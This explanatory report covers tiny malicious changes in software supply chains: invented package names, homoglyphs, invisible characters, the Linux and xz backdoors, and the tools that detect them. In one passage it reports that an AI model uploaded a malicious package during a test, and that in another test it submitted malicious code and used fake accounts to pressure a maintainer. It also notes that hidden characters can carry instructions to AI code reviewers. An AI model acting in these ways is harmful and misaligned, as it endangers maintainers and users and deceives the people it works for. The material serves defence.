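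Few people seem to have exploited invented package names so far. Of 2,282 such names, 25 (about 1%) had become real packages within roughly six months. One carried malware, and Churilov did not inspect the code of most of the others. If the models produced these 25 names as often as the other invented ones, about one in 2,000 of all the package names they gave would lead to a package that someone registered after a model invented its name. But attackers would choose the names that models repeat most often, so the risk could rise quickly if more attackers tried.

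Churilov had also accidentally published the list of shared names, which made it possible to test whether publicity attracts registrations. Published and unpublished names became real packages at about the same rate, but the comparison was small and would probably have missed any increase smaller than tenfold.

The models also suggested at least 23 packages that had hosted malware and that the registries had since removed. A reviewer who searches for one of these names may find old tutorials or discussions that mention it, which could make it look more trustworthy than a name with no history.

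### Why a reviewer cannot judge an unfamiliar name by eye

A reader can compare a misspelled package name with the familiar name it resembles. An invented name is harder to spot because it is usually spelled correctly and describes what the package should do. AI models have the same difficulty. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models with requests that named a package to use. The models noticed misspellings of real package names 86% of the time, but when the name was correctly spelled and fictional, they wrote code for it 94% of the time.

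How often DeepSeek V3.2 uses nonexistent packages depends heavily on the wording of the request. In Churilov's experiment, where the model chose its own packages, it invented 4.8% of the names. When Dasu and colleagues asked it to use nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages, it complied with all 22 requests. A developer who puts a half-remembered package name in a prompt may therefore get fluent code that makes the name seem correct.

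The explanation that comes with the code can be just as misleading. Another model in the experiment described a nonexistent package as a Microsoft library and explained how to install it. In two-thirds of the cases where models made something up, their output showed no sign of uncertainty.

Even researchers who study package names can misjudge them. In earlier versions of his paper, Churilov listed 121 Python names as invented by all five models, but 26 were correct import names that, like sklearn (from the package scikit-learn), differ from the package name. Three more belonged to packages missing from an outdated list.

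Experts also disagree about why real lookalike packages were registered. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* gives loadsh, a misspelling of lodash, as an example of typosquatting. According to *Beyond Typosquatting*, loadsh contained no malicious code and was registered to keep attackers from using the name. The misspelling fits both accounts equally well.

Looking up a package name in the registry shows whether the package exists, but not who published it or why. Spracklen and colleagues point out that an attacker can register an invented name and add a convincing description, documentation and a project page. SLSA (2024), a project that sets standards for software supply chain security, concludes that asking developers to verify packages from download counts and similar details doesn't scale and is prone to human error. People get tired, hurry and misread the details.

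Copying the package name from the original project's website is more reliable, but a name the model made up has no original project. Failing to find one suggests that the model may have invented the name.

Checking a package's name does not protect against a malicious version of the genuine package. In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of two genuine Python packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. PyPI (2026) reports that the malicious LiteLLM was available for two and a half hours. People install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, and between 40% and 50% of installations took the newest version automatically.

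### Swapped and hidden characters in real projects

In 2025, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, learned that they had accepted a web address containing a homoglyph, a character that looks identical to another. James Fuller, a regular contributor, had swapped the character in a pull request that tidied up a set of scripts, and he later told the team about it in a presentation. According to Daniel Stenberg (2025), curl's lead developer, no human reviewer or automated check had flagged the change.

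The reviewers could see in the diff that the line had changed, but changed lines are common in a large cleanup. Stenberg notes that a careful attacker would make the swap alongside a real and expected fix to the same line, which would fully explain why the diff marked it. The project later added an automated check for unexpected characters.

This single test used one character and an unknown number of reviewers, so it can't provide a detection rate. But the reviewers were experienced, worked on security-sensitive software, and were reviewing as they normally would. Signal detection theory predicts this result for a perfect homoglyph when the only remaining clue has an innocent explanation.

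The GlassWorm campaign hid malicious code in characters that nearly every editor displays as blank space. Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code* reports that researchers at Aikido Security found at least 151 GitHub repositories that attackers had altered between 3 and 9 March 2026. Around the hidden code, the attackers made small, ordinary-looking changes that matched each project's style. Aikido suspects they used AI models to write these changes, because tailoring so many by hand would have taken too long.

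GlassWorm is a borderline case of a tiny deviation. The visible change was small, but the invisible text held a whole malicious program, which needed a short piece of ordinary code to run it. A suspicious reviewer could have questioned that code. The 151 repositories also shouldn't be counted as failures of code review, because the same group had used stolen passwords and access keys in earlier attacks, and these can let an attacker change a project without review.

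### One visible character in Linux and xz

In November 2003, someone broke into a server that held a copy of the Linux source code and added two lines. They looked like a routine check for invalid options, but a condition contained one equals sign where two belonged, so the code made the user the administrator instead of checking whether they already were. Any program that called the altered function in a particular way would have gained full control of the computer.

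An automatic comparison caught the change before a person did. Linux's developers kept the main version of the code in a different system, and the comparison showed that the copy contained a change with no matching record in the original. Larry McVoy, whose company ran that system, reported the discrepancy. When other developers saw the two lines on the project's mailing list, they soon worked out what the single equals sign did.

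The experts saw two lines that they already knew to be unauthorised, like the proofreaders who worked with marked errors. The case is sometimes told as a success for expert reading, but because the attacker had bypassed review, it does not show whether the same developers would have spotted the missing equals sign in a normal review of a large change.

The best-known recent backdoor, in the compression software xz, also involved a single character, though only in a supporting role. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years and become one of its maintainers. In early 2024, two official releases contained hidden code that could give an attacker access to computers through a standard program for remote logins. Most of that code was disguised as test data, and a crucial piece appeared only in the release files, so someone who read every diff in the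 public repository would not have seen all of it.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the xz backdoor in March 2024 while measuring database performance, not while reviewing xz. He investigated because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual.

After Freund's warning, other people went back through Jia Tan's earlier changes and found a stray full stop in a file that controls how the software is built. It made an automatic test always fail, so some versions of xz were built without a protective feature. The full stop was clearly visible in the diff and had been public for about a month, but people found it only once they had a strong reason to distrust its author. The change had come from a maintainer, and experiments with job titles suggest that reviewers may judge code more kindly when they trust whoever submitted it.

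### Incidents caused by AI models

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a cybersecurity test. The UK AI Security Institute reported that, in one of its own tests, the same model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The first incident involved a whole package, and the second combined a malicious contribution with social pressure. Neither is a known case of a tiny malicious change.

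The second incident still matters for reviewers because it shows that a model can put pressure on people as well as change code. Accounts that were probably fake also pressed the original maintainer of xz to accept help before Jia Tan gained control. A maintainer who is hurried or criticised is less likely to notice a stray full stop in the code.

### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports cover only the malicious changes that someone detected, so they can't show how many go undetected. For example, fabrice was missing from every count of known malicious packages until November 2024, although thousands of people had downloaded it. Average survival times also leave out malicious packages that are still available, so the real averages are probably longer.

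Successful reviews are missing from the public record of incidents. If a reviewer notices a wrong character and rejects the change, the author can call it a typo, and usually nobody investigates further. Suppose attackers submit 100 tiny malicious changes. Reviewers might stop 99 without realising they were attacks, while one gets through and later becomes public. Or reviewers might stop none, and 99 might remain hidden. The public record would contain one incident in either case, so it can't show how often review succeeds.

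Search methods also affect which incidents are found. A program that looks for misspelled package names finds only attacks that use them, and security companies tend to publish the campaigns that their own products detected. Aikido believes that the 151 repositories it found are only a fraction of those affected, because many had disappeared before it published its findings. The curl case became public because the person who made the change wanted to teach the team something. If a reviewer had caught the changed letter, the story would have been less surprising and fewer people would have heard it.

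If reviewers miss homoglyphs or invisible characters, a team can partly make up for it by searching its old code for unusual code points. When curl's developers did so, they found some that had got in by mistake. No similar search exists for a missing equals sign or a stray full stop, because the line still contains only ordinary characters. Such a change can stay in a program until someone works out what the line does or notices that the program is behaving strangely.

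## Tests of the tools that check characters and dependencies

Software easily tells a Cyrillic letter from a Latin one because it compares code points rather than glyphs, so simple programs can catch some changes that people miss completely. They help much less with a reversed comparison sign, because both versions are valid code and telling which is right requires knowing the program's purpose. Published tests of the character checks are small and mostly count what a tool caught without counting its false alarms.

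### How Unicode finds lookalike names

The Unicode Consortium publishes a table that gives each confusable character a prototype, a standard character or short sequence that represents everything resembling it. The prototype of the Cyrillic а, for example, is the Latin a. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) explains how to use the table to turn a name into a "skeleton". For names written from left to right, this takes four steps:

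1. Split each accented character into a plain character and an accent.
2. Delete characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Split accented characters again, in case the third step produced new ones.

Two names are confusable if their skeletons are identical. The standard's example compares "paypal" with a copy that contains the Cyrillic а. Neither version has accents or invisible characters, so the first two steps change nothing. The third step replaces the Cyrillic а with a Latin a and leaves the Latin letters unchanged. Both skeletons are "paypal", so the method reports a match even though the code points differ.

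Names of different lengths can also match, because the prototype of œ is an o followed by an e. If a name contains Arabic or Hebrew letters, the method first puts its characters in the order they appear on screen, because two such names can look identical even though the computer stores their characters in different orders.

The method sometimes matches characters that don't look much alike. If one character resembles a second and the second resembles a third, all three get the same prototype. For instance, a Coptic letter is matched to the Latin c because both resemble a Greek letter. This may partly explain why crowd workers rated a few of the listed pairs "very distinct". The Consortium considered measuring how close two characters are, but decided this would need much more computation and better data.

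False alarms depend even more on which names a tool compares. The word "scope" has a lookalike made entirely of Cyrillic letters, so a tool that flagged every name with a possible lookalike would flag "scope" wherever it appeared. The Consortium warns that such tests will flag many legitimate names. A tool that looks for two confusable names in the same program would flag "scope" only if the Cyrillic version were there too.

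The table and rules also change, so tools that use different versions of Unicode can give different results for the same name. Some languages need an invisible joining character for correct spelling, and the latest version, *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), narrows the contexts in which an identifier should contain one.

### What compilers warn about

Boucher and Anderson (2023) showed in *Trojan Source* that code can look different to a reviewer than to a compiler. The work first became public in 2021, and they coordinated the disclosure with tool makers across the industry, several of which responded within months. The Unicode Consortium formed a group of experts in early 2022, and Davis describes the group's main result, the standard for handling source code that the Consortium now publishes.

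GCC 12, a version of the widely used C compiler, warns by default about the invisible characters that control the direction of Arabic and Hebrew text, and prints them as readable codes (Red Hat, 2022). The default setting reports only unpaired characters, which change the direction of text inside a comment or quoted text without changing it back. A stricter setting reports all of them, according to *Malcolm: Prevent Trojan Source attacks with GCC 12* (2022), a discussion on the news site LWN. People who write comments in Hebrew may need these characters, so the stricter setting suits some projects better than others. Davis and colleagues point out that Hebrew letters can reorder a line without any control characters, so neither setting covers every case.

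The Rust compiler warns when two names in a package are confusable. It also warns when an alphabet appears in a package only through lookalike letters. Rust's *MIXED_SCRIPT_CONFUSABLES*, the manual page for this second warning, explains that the compiler doesn't give it if other names in the package contain letters from the same alphabet that nobody could confuse, since the programmer is then probably using that alphabet on purpose. This avoids many false alarms, but it leaves a project with Russian names with only the first check.

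How much code a tool compares also affects what it finds. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a C function whose name looks like the standard function `isspace` but is entirely in Cyrillic. An editor that compares names only within one file would miss the match if the real function is in another file. A compiler tracks which names are available at each point in the program, so it can compare a new name with names from outside libraries and ignore two similar variables that the program never uses in the same place.

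All of these comparisons work only if both names are present. In the curl test, the homoglyph was in a web address, not an identifier, so a comparison of identifiers would have missed it.

### A dispute over whom the warnings burden

In November 2021, a programmer proposed adding a check for confusable names to clang-tidy, a program from the LLVM compiler project that looks for mistakes in C and C++ code. In the public review, *Confusable identifiers detection* (serge-sans-paille, 2021), reviewer Aaron Ballman objected that the check seemed to cover lookalikes from other alphabets but not 1, l and I, or O and 0. He thought this would make other alphabets seem dangerous and the Latin alphabet safe, and would treat programmers differently depending on their native language.

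Other reviewers replied that LLVM should follow Unicode's table instead of inventing its own rules. One of them then found that the table does pair 1 with l and 0 with O. Ballman admitted he had missed this, but still doubted that the check would work well in practice or that enough people would use it. The reviewer who had found the entries complained that the check skipped the steps that split accented characters, so it would miss some lookalikes. LLVM accepted the check in June 2022, after an earlier version had crashed on ordinary code. Ballman approved it but recorded that he disagreed, partly because he expected extra false alarms.

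Ballman's original objection does apply to Rust, which exempts pairs such as 1 and l. That exemption is reasonable in a programmer's font, and the Unicode Consortium likewise suggests that an editor could skip pairs that look distinct in its own font. But a reviewer may read the same code in another font in an email or on a web page, so a project that cares about these pairs needs a separate check.

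How much a warning burdens people who use non-Latin alphabets depends largely on how it works. The Consortium advises against highlighting every character that resembles a basic Latin one, because of "unacceptable false positive rates" in code that uses other alphabets, though it gives no figure for these rates. Programmers who use those alphabets would turn the highlighting off, even though they are the most likely to type a letter with the wrong keyboard layout. Comparing whole names burdens them less, since a program with Russian names triggers a warning only when two of those names look alike.

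Checks for mixed alphabets fall between these two methods. A crude check would flag HTTPЗапрос ("HTTP request"), a name Russian programmers have good reason to use. The Consortium recommends dividing names at visible boundaries, such as the change from capitals to lowercase letters, and checking each part. HTTPЗапрос then causes no warning, because HTTP is all Latin and Запрос is all Cyrillic. Строкa still causes one, because it is Cyrillic except for its last letter, which is Latin. The Cyrillic imitation of `isspace` would pass because it doesn't mix alphabets.

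### Warnings on code-hosting sites

Reviewers often read a diff in a web browser, where they see no compiler warnings unless the project displays them. In December 2023, Müller (2023), in *Unicode tricks in pull requests*, tested what three hosting sites reveal about suspicious changes:

| Change in the pull request | GitHub | GitLab | Bitbucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyph in a variable name | No warning | No warning | No warning |
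| Invisible character | No warning | No warning | No warning |
| Character that reverses the text direction | Warning | Warning | Warning |
| Altered operator in code that also moved | Not marked | Not marked | Not marked |
| Altered operator in reformatted code | Not marked | Not marked | Marked |

Müller's company sells a rival tool for reading diffs, so it benefits from pointing out these gaps. He also tried only about one example of each change and didn't measure false alarms. But anyone can repeat the test, because he published the examples.

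The sites that detected reversed text showed it in different ways. GitHub explained the problem and let the reviewer switch between the two versions. Bitbucket replaced the hidden character with its code point. GitLab added a small symbol that a reviewer could mistake for a character missing from the font. All three count as successes in the table, but a reviewer would be more likely to understand the problem on GitHub or Bitbucket than on GitLab.

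The table is out of date for GitHub, which introduced its warning about reversed text in 2021 (*Warning about bidirectional Unicode text*) and added one for hidden characters in May 2025. GitHub (2025) advises people who see the newer warning to open the file in an editor that shows hidden characters, such as Visual Studio Code, which highlights them by default. They then have to decide whether the characters are necessary. Neither announcement covers visible homoglyphs, but GitHub told curl's lead developer later in May 2025 that it was working on a fix for those. A team can check what its code-hosting site does today by opening a harmless pull request with one of Müller's examples.

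Some smaller sites have gone further. Gitea warns about "ambiguous Unicode characters", including the kind of swap that nobody noticed in curl. A user of another site, OneDev, asked for the same feature in *Detecting malicious unicode in merge requests*, and the developers marked the request as completed.

### Banning unexpected characters

Curl's developers chose a stricter method that doesn't depend on the hosting site. Every proposed change now triggers an automatic scan of all the project's files. The scan exempts a few named files and permits a short list of characters outside the basic English set. It fails if it finds any other character outside that set, whether in a variable name, a comment or a web address. Before turning it on, the developers replaced unusual characters in their test files with escape codes, which represent a character with ordinary letters and digits.

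This works well for curl because nearly all of its files contain only basic English characters. The scan catches every homoglyph from another alphabet that is not on the permitted list, and it causes few false alarms. In a project with Arabic comments or Japanese variable names, it would constantly flag legitimate text. Such a project could ban only invisible characters and compare names to find homoglyphs. *Silent but deadly* (Yanev, 2024) describes Minder, a tool that takes a similar approach. It checks the lines in each pull request for invisible characters and mixed alphabets, and comments where it finds them.

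### Checks for visible changes

Character scans can't detect a wrong plus sign or a missing equals sign, because the correct and incorrect lines both contain only ordinary characters. Programmers have other tools for these mistakes, each detecting a different kind of inconsistency.

A type checker verifies that each value is of a kind that an operation accepts, such as a number or text. In Java, `if (level = 2)` doesn't compile, because a condition must be true or false and this one produces a number. The check doesn't help if the variable itself holds true or false, since `if (isAdmin = true)` is valid Java and always succeeds. C accepts numbers as conditions, but the C compilers GCC and Clang can warn about a single equals sign there. Programmers who intend an assignment can turn off the warning by adding an extra pair of brackets. The two lines that someone added to Linux in 2003 had those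 brackets.

Warnings about unused or undeclared variables can catch a wrong name and occasionally a homoglyph. In Yanev's example, a function meant to remove forbidden characters from a username stores the cleaned name in a variable spelled with a Cyrillic а, then returns the original name unchanged. A tool that doesn't check alphabets could still report the misspelled variable as undeclared or unused. But it would not flag Unicode's table-clearing example, because the Cyrillic counter controls its own loop and is therefore in use.

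Static analysis tools check code for known mistakes without running it, and some also trace how values move through the program. A common rule reports a missing `break`, one of the two defects that Fregnan and colleagues planted. No general rule could report the other, `> 2` in place of `>= 2`, because both are normal comparisons. To detect it, someone would have to specify which customers deserve a discount in a form the tool can check.

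An automatic test can catch that defect if it includes the right case. Suppose the correct code gives a 10% discount when `level >= 2`, and the project tests it with customers at levels 1, 3 and 4. The following table shows which one-character changes would make at least one test fail:

| Change | Tests at levels 1, 3 and 4 | With a test at level 2 as well |
|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | Missed | Caught |
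| `>=` becomes `<=` | Caught | Caught |
| `2` becomes `3` | Missed | Caught |
| `10` becomes `11` | Caught | Caught |

The first three tests run every part of this code, so a report on test coverage would show 100%, yet they miss half of the changes. Mutation testing reveals such gaps. A program makes many small changes to the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests after each. If the tests still pass, a real change that small could get through in the same place. Mutation testing is slow on large programs, and some of its changes don't affect what the code does, so people have to sort the important gaps from the harmless ones. It is probably worth the effort for code that handles money or passwords, because it measures how well the tests catch the kind of change that reviewers miss.

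Some changes get past all of these tools. Many programs scramble passwords through thousands of rounds of calculation, so that anyone who steals the scrambled versions needs a long time to guess the originals. If someone removes a zero from 100,000 rounds, guessing becomes ten times faster. The new number is valid, the program still uses it, and people can still log in, so the usual tests pass. They also pass if someone lengthens a time limit, substitutes a web address that the tests never contact, or adds a condition that matters only for one unusual input. A team can write a specific rule or test for a setting, but only if someone has recognized that the setting is important.

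Better diffs can also help people find visible changes. When a line moves or gets new line breaks, many diffs show the whole passage as deleted and added again, which makes a single altered operator easy to miss. Müller notes that a reviewer can run the same formatter on the old code and compare the result with the new code, which leaves only the real differences. Projects can make this unnecessary by requiring separate pull requests for formatting and for changes in behaviour. He also warns that people who read a pull request one commit at a time can overlook edits made while merging two versions, so they should read the complete diff as well.

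### Comparing package names

Tools that look for lookalike dependencies often use edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into another. A program works it out from the beginnings of the two names. If d(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of one name and the first j characters of the other, then

d(i, j) = min[d(i − 1, j) + 1, d(i, j − 1) + 1, d(i − 1, j − 1) + s]

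where s is 0 if the last characters of the two beginnings are the same and 1 if they differ. The first six letters of fabric and its malicious imitation fabrice are identical, so the distance between those parts is 0. The final e adds one insertion, which makes the total 1.

Edit distance and Unicode's skeletons catch different names:

| Name | Similar name | Edit distance | Same skeleton? |
|---|---|---|---|
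| jeIlyfish | jellyfish | 1 | Yes |
| 1odash | lodash | 1 | Yes |
| fabrice | fabric | 1 | No |
| crossenv | cross-env | 1 | No |
| loadsh | lodash | 2 | No |
| sklearn | scikit-learn | 5 | No |

Some versions of edit distance count a swap of two neighbouring letters as one step, which would reduce the distance for loadsh to 1. Raising the limit to five would catch sklearn but also match a huge number of unrelated short names. An imitation that adds "config" to a trusted name is at least six steps away, so edit distance also misses the plausible variants that made up most of the imitations in Sonatype's count.

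Most similar names in a registry are harmless, but a single project has to check only a few of them. In April 2022, about 15% of npm packages were little used and had names that people could confuse with those of popular packages. A team that added 20 packages a year at random would get about three warnings, and real teams would get fewer because they mostly choose popular packages. Checking three names a year is worthwhile even if all of them are harmless.

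Registries can also reject confusing names at registration. npm rejects a new name that differs from an existing one only in punctuation, so nobody could register crossenv today while cross-env exists. PyPI also ignores punctuation when comparing names, and it treats 0 as o, and 1 and i as l. That rule would block a new jeIlyfish, which replaces an l in jellyfish with a capital I, but not a new fabrice, which adds an e to fabric.

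### Controlling what a program installs

A lockfile detects any change in a package's contents after the team has chosen it. This works only if the automatic build installs exactly what the lockfile lists and stops when the lockfile and the list of dependencies don't match. Hosting sites often hide lockfiles from the diff, so software should also report every new package and every download address that doesn't belong to the expected registry. A reviewer can then read a short list instead of thousands of generated lines.

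An approved list goes further by blocking every package that the team hasn't accepted, including misspelled names, plausible variants and names that an AI model invented. It also blocks harmless new packages, so someone has to look up each one. Deciding whether to approve a named package is easier than noticing a strange name in a large diff, and it only has to be done once per package. The list offers no protection if that person approves the wrong package, and hurried approvals would soon make it useless.

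Some package managers can be set to install a new version only after it has been public for a set time. A one-day wait would have blocked the malicious version of LiteLLM, which was gone within hours, but not fabrice, which stayed available for years.

The wait should apply to every version, not just to new packages, because some attackers publish a harmless package first and add malicious code later. Waiting also delays security fixes, so a team needs a quick way to make exceptions and someone to judge when they are justified.

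A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a package. npm and PyPI support such records. They can reveal that a package supposedly built from a well-known project came from somewhere else, but only if someone has configured the software with the expected source. An imitation package with its own public source code can have a valid record. Provenance might have exposed the piece of the xz backdoor that appeared only in the release files, but not the parts disguised as test data in the public repository.

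### AI reviewers

AI models now review a large share of code changes, often as the only recorded reviewer. *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists GitHub Copilot's reviews alongside the site's security checks and scans of whole repositories.

A language model receives text as numbers derived from the stored characters, so a Cyrillic а and a Latin a reach it as different inputs. It may therefore be able to detect a perfect homoglyph, which a person can't distinguish by sight. But the model also receives text that a human reviewer can't see, which someone could use to give it instructions. GitHub warns that hidden characters can cause code to appear one way and be interpreted another, "especially by AI". Teams should therefore run the character scan first and let the model read only files that pass.

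The evidence on package names comes from models that were writing code. The models Dasu and colleagues tested noticed most misspelled names but seldom questioned fictional ones. Ordinary software does better on both tasks. Comparing names with a list of known packages catches every one-letter misspelling of a name on the list, and a registry lookup shows whether a package exists. An AI reviewer that can use these tools should do much better than one that relies on its memory, so a test of the model alone may be a poor measure of the system a team actually uses.

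Evidence on visible mistakes is just as indirect. Professionals in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* found no more planted problems with a GPT-4 review than without one, but GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models probably find many more faults. Teams need both a hit rate for tiny deviations and a false alarm rate, because false alarms determine whether people keep reading the warnings. If an AI reviewer flagged 90% of malicious changes and 1% of harmless ones, and one change in 1,000 was malicious, then among 10,000 changes it would catch nine of the ten malicious ones and raise about 100 false alarms. Only about one warning in 12 would be real.

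An AI reviewer could be most useful for changes that fixed rules can't judge, such as a comparison sign that contradicts the comment above it. It could also write and run a test for the doubtful case. A failed test on a specific input, such as membership level 2, gives the human reviewer something concrete to check, unlike a general warning. The protection is weaker if the same model wrote the code, since it may have misunderstood what the code was meant to do both times.

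### What each tool covers

The table leaves out AI reviewers, whose detection rates for most of these changes are unknown. "Partly" means a tool catches some cases, depending on how the team sets it up.

| Deviation | Character scan | Compiler and static analysis | Automatic tests | Dependency controls | Left to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyph in an identifier | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Decide whether the letter belongs there |
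| Homoglyph in a web address or other text | Yes, if the project bans unexpected characters | No | Rarely | No | Decide whether the letter belongs there |
| Invisible or direction-changing character | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Decide whether the text needs it |
| Visible slip of a known kind, such as a missing `break` | No | Often | Partly | No | Read the warning and question any attempt to turn it off |
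| Valid but wrong operator, variable or number | No | Rarely | Only if a test includes the affected case | No | Compare the code with what it should do |
| Misspelled package name | Only for pairs such as 1 and l | No | Rarely | Yes | Confirm the correct name |
| Plausible variant or invented package name | No | No | Rarely | Approved list | Find out who publishes the package and whether the program needs it |
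| Malicious version of a genuine package | No | Rarely | Rarely | Waiting period, sometimes provenance | Decide when to update and when to make an exception |
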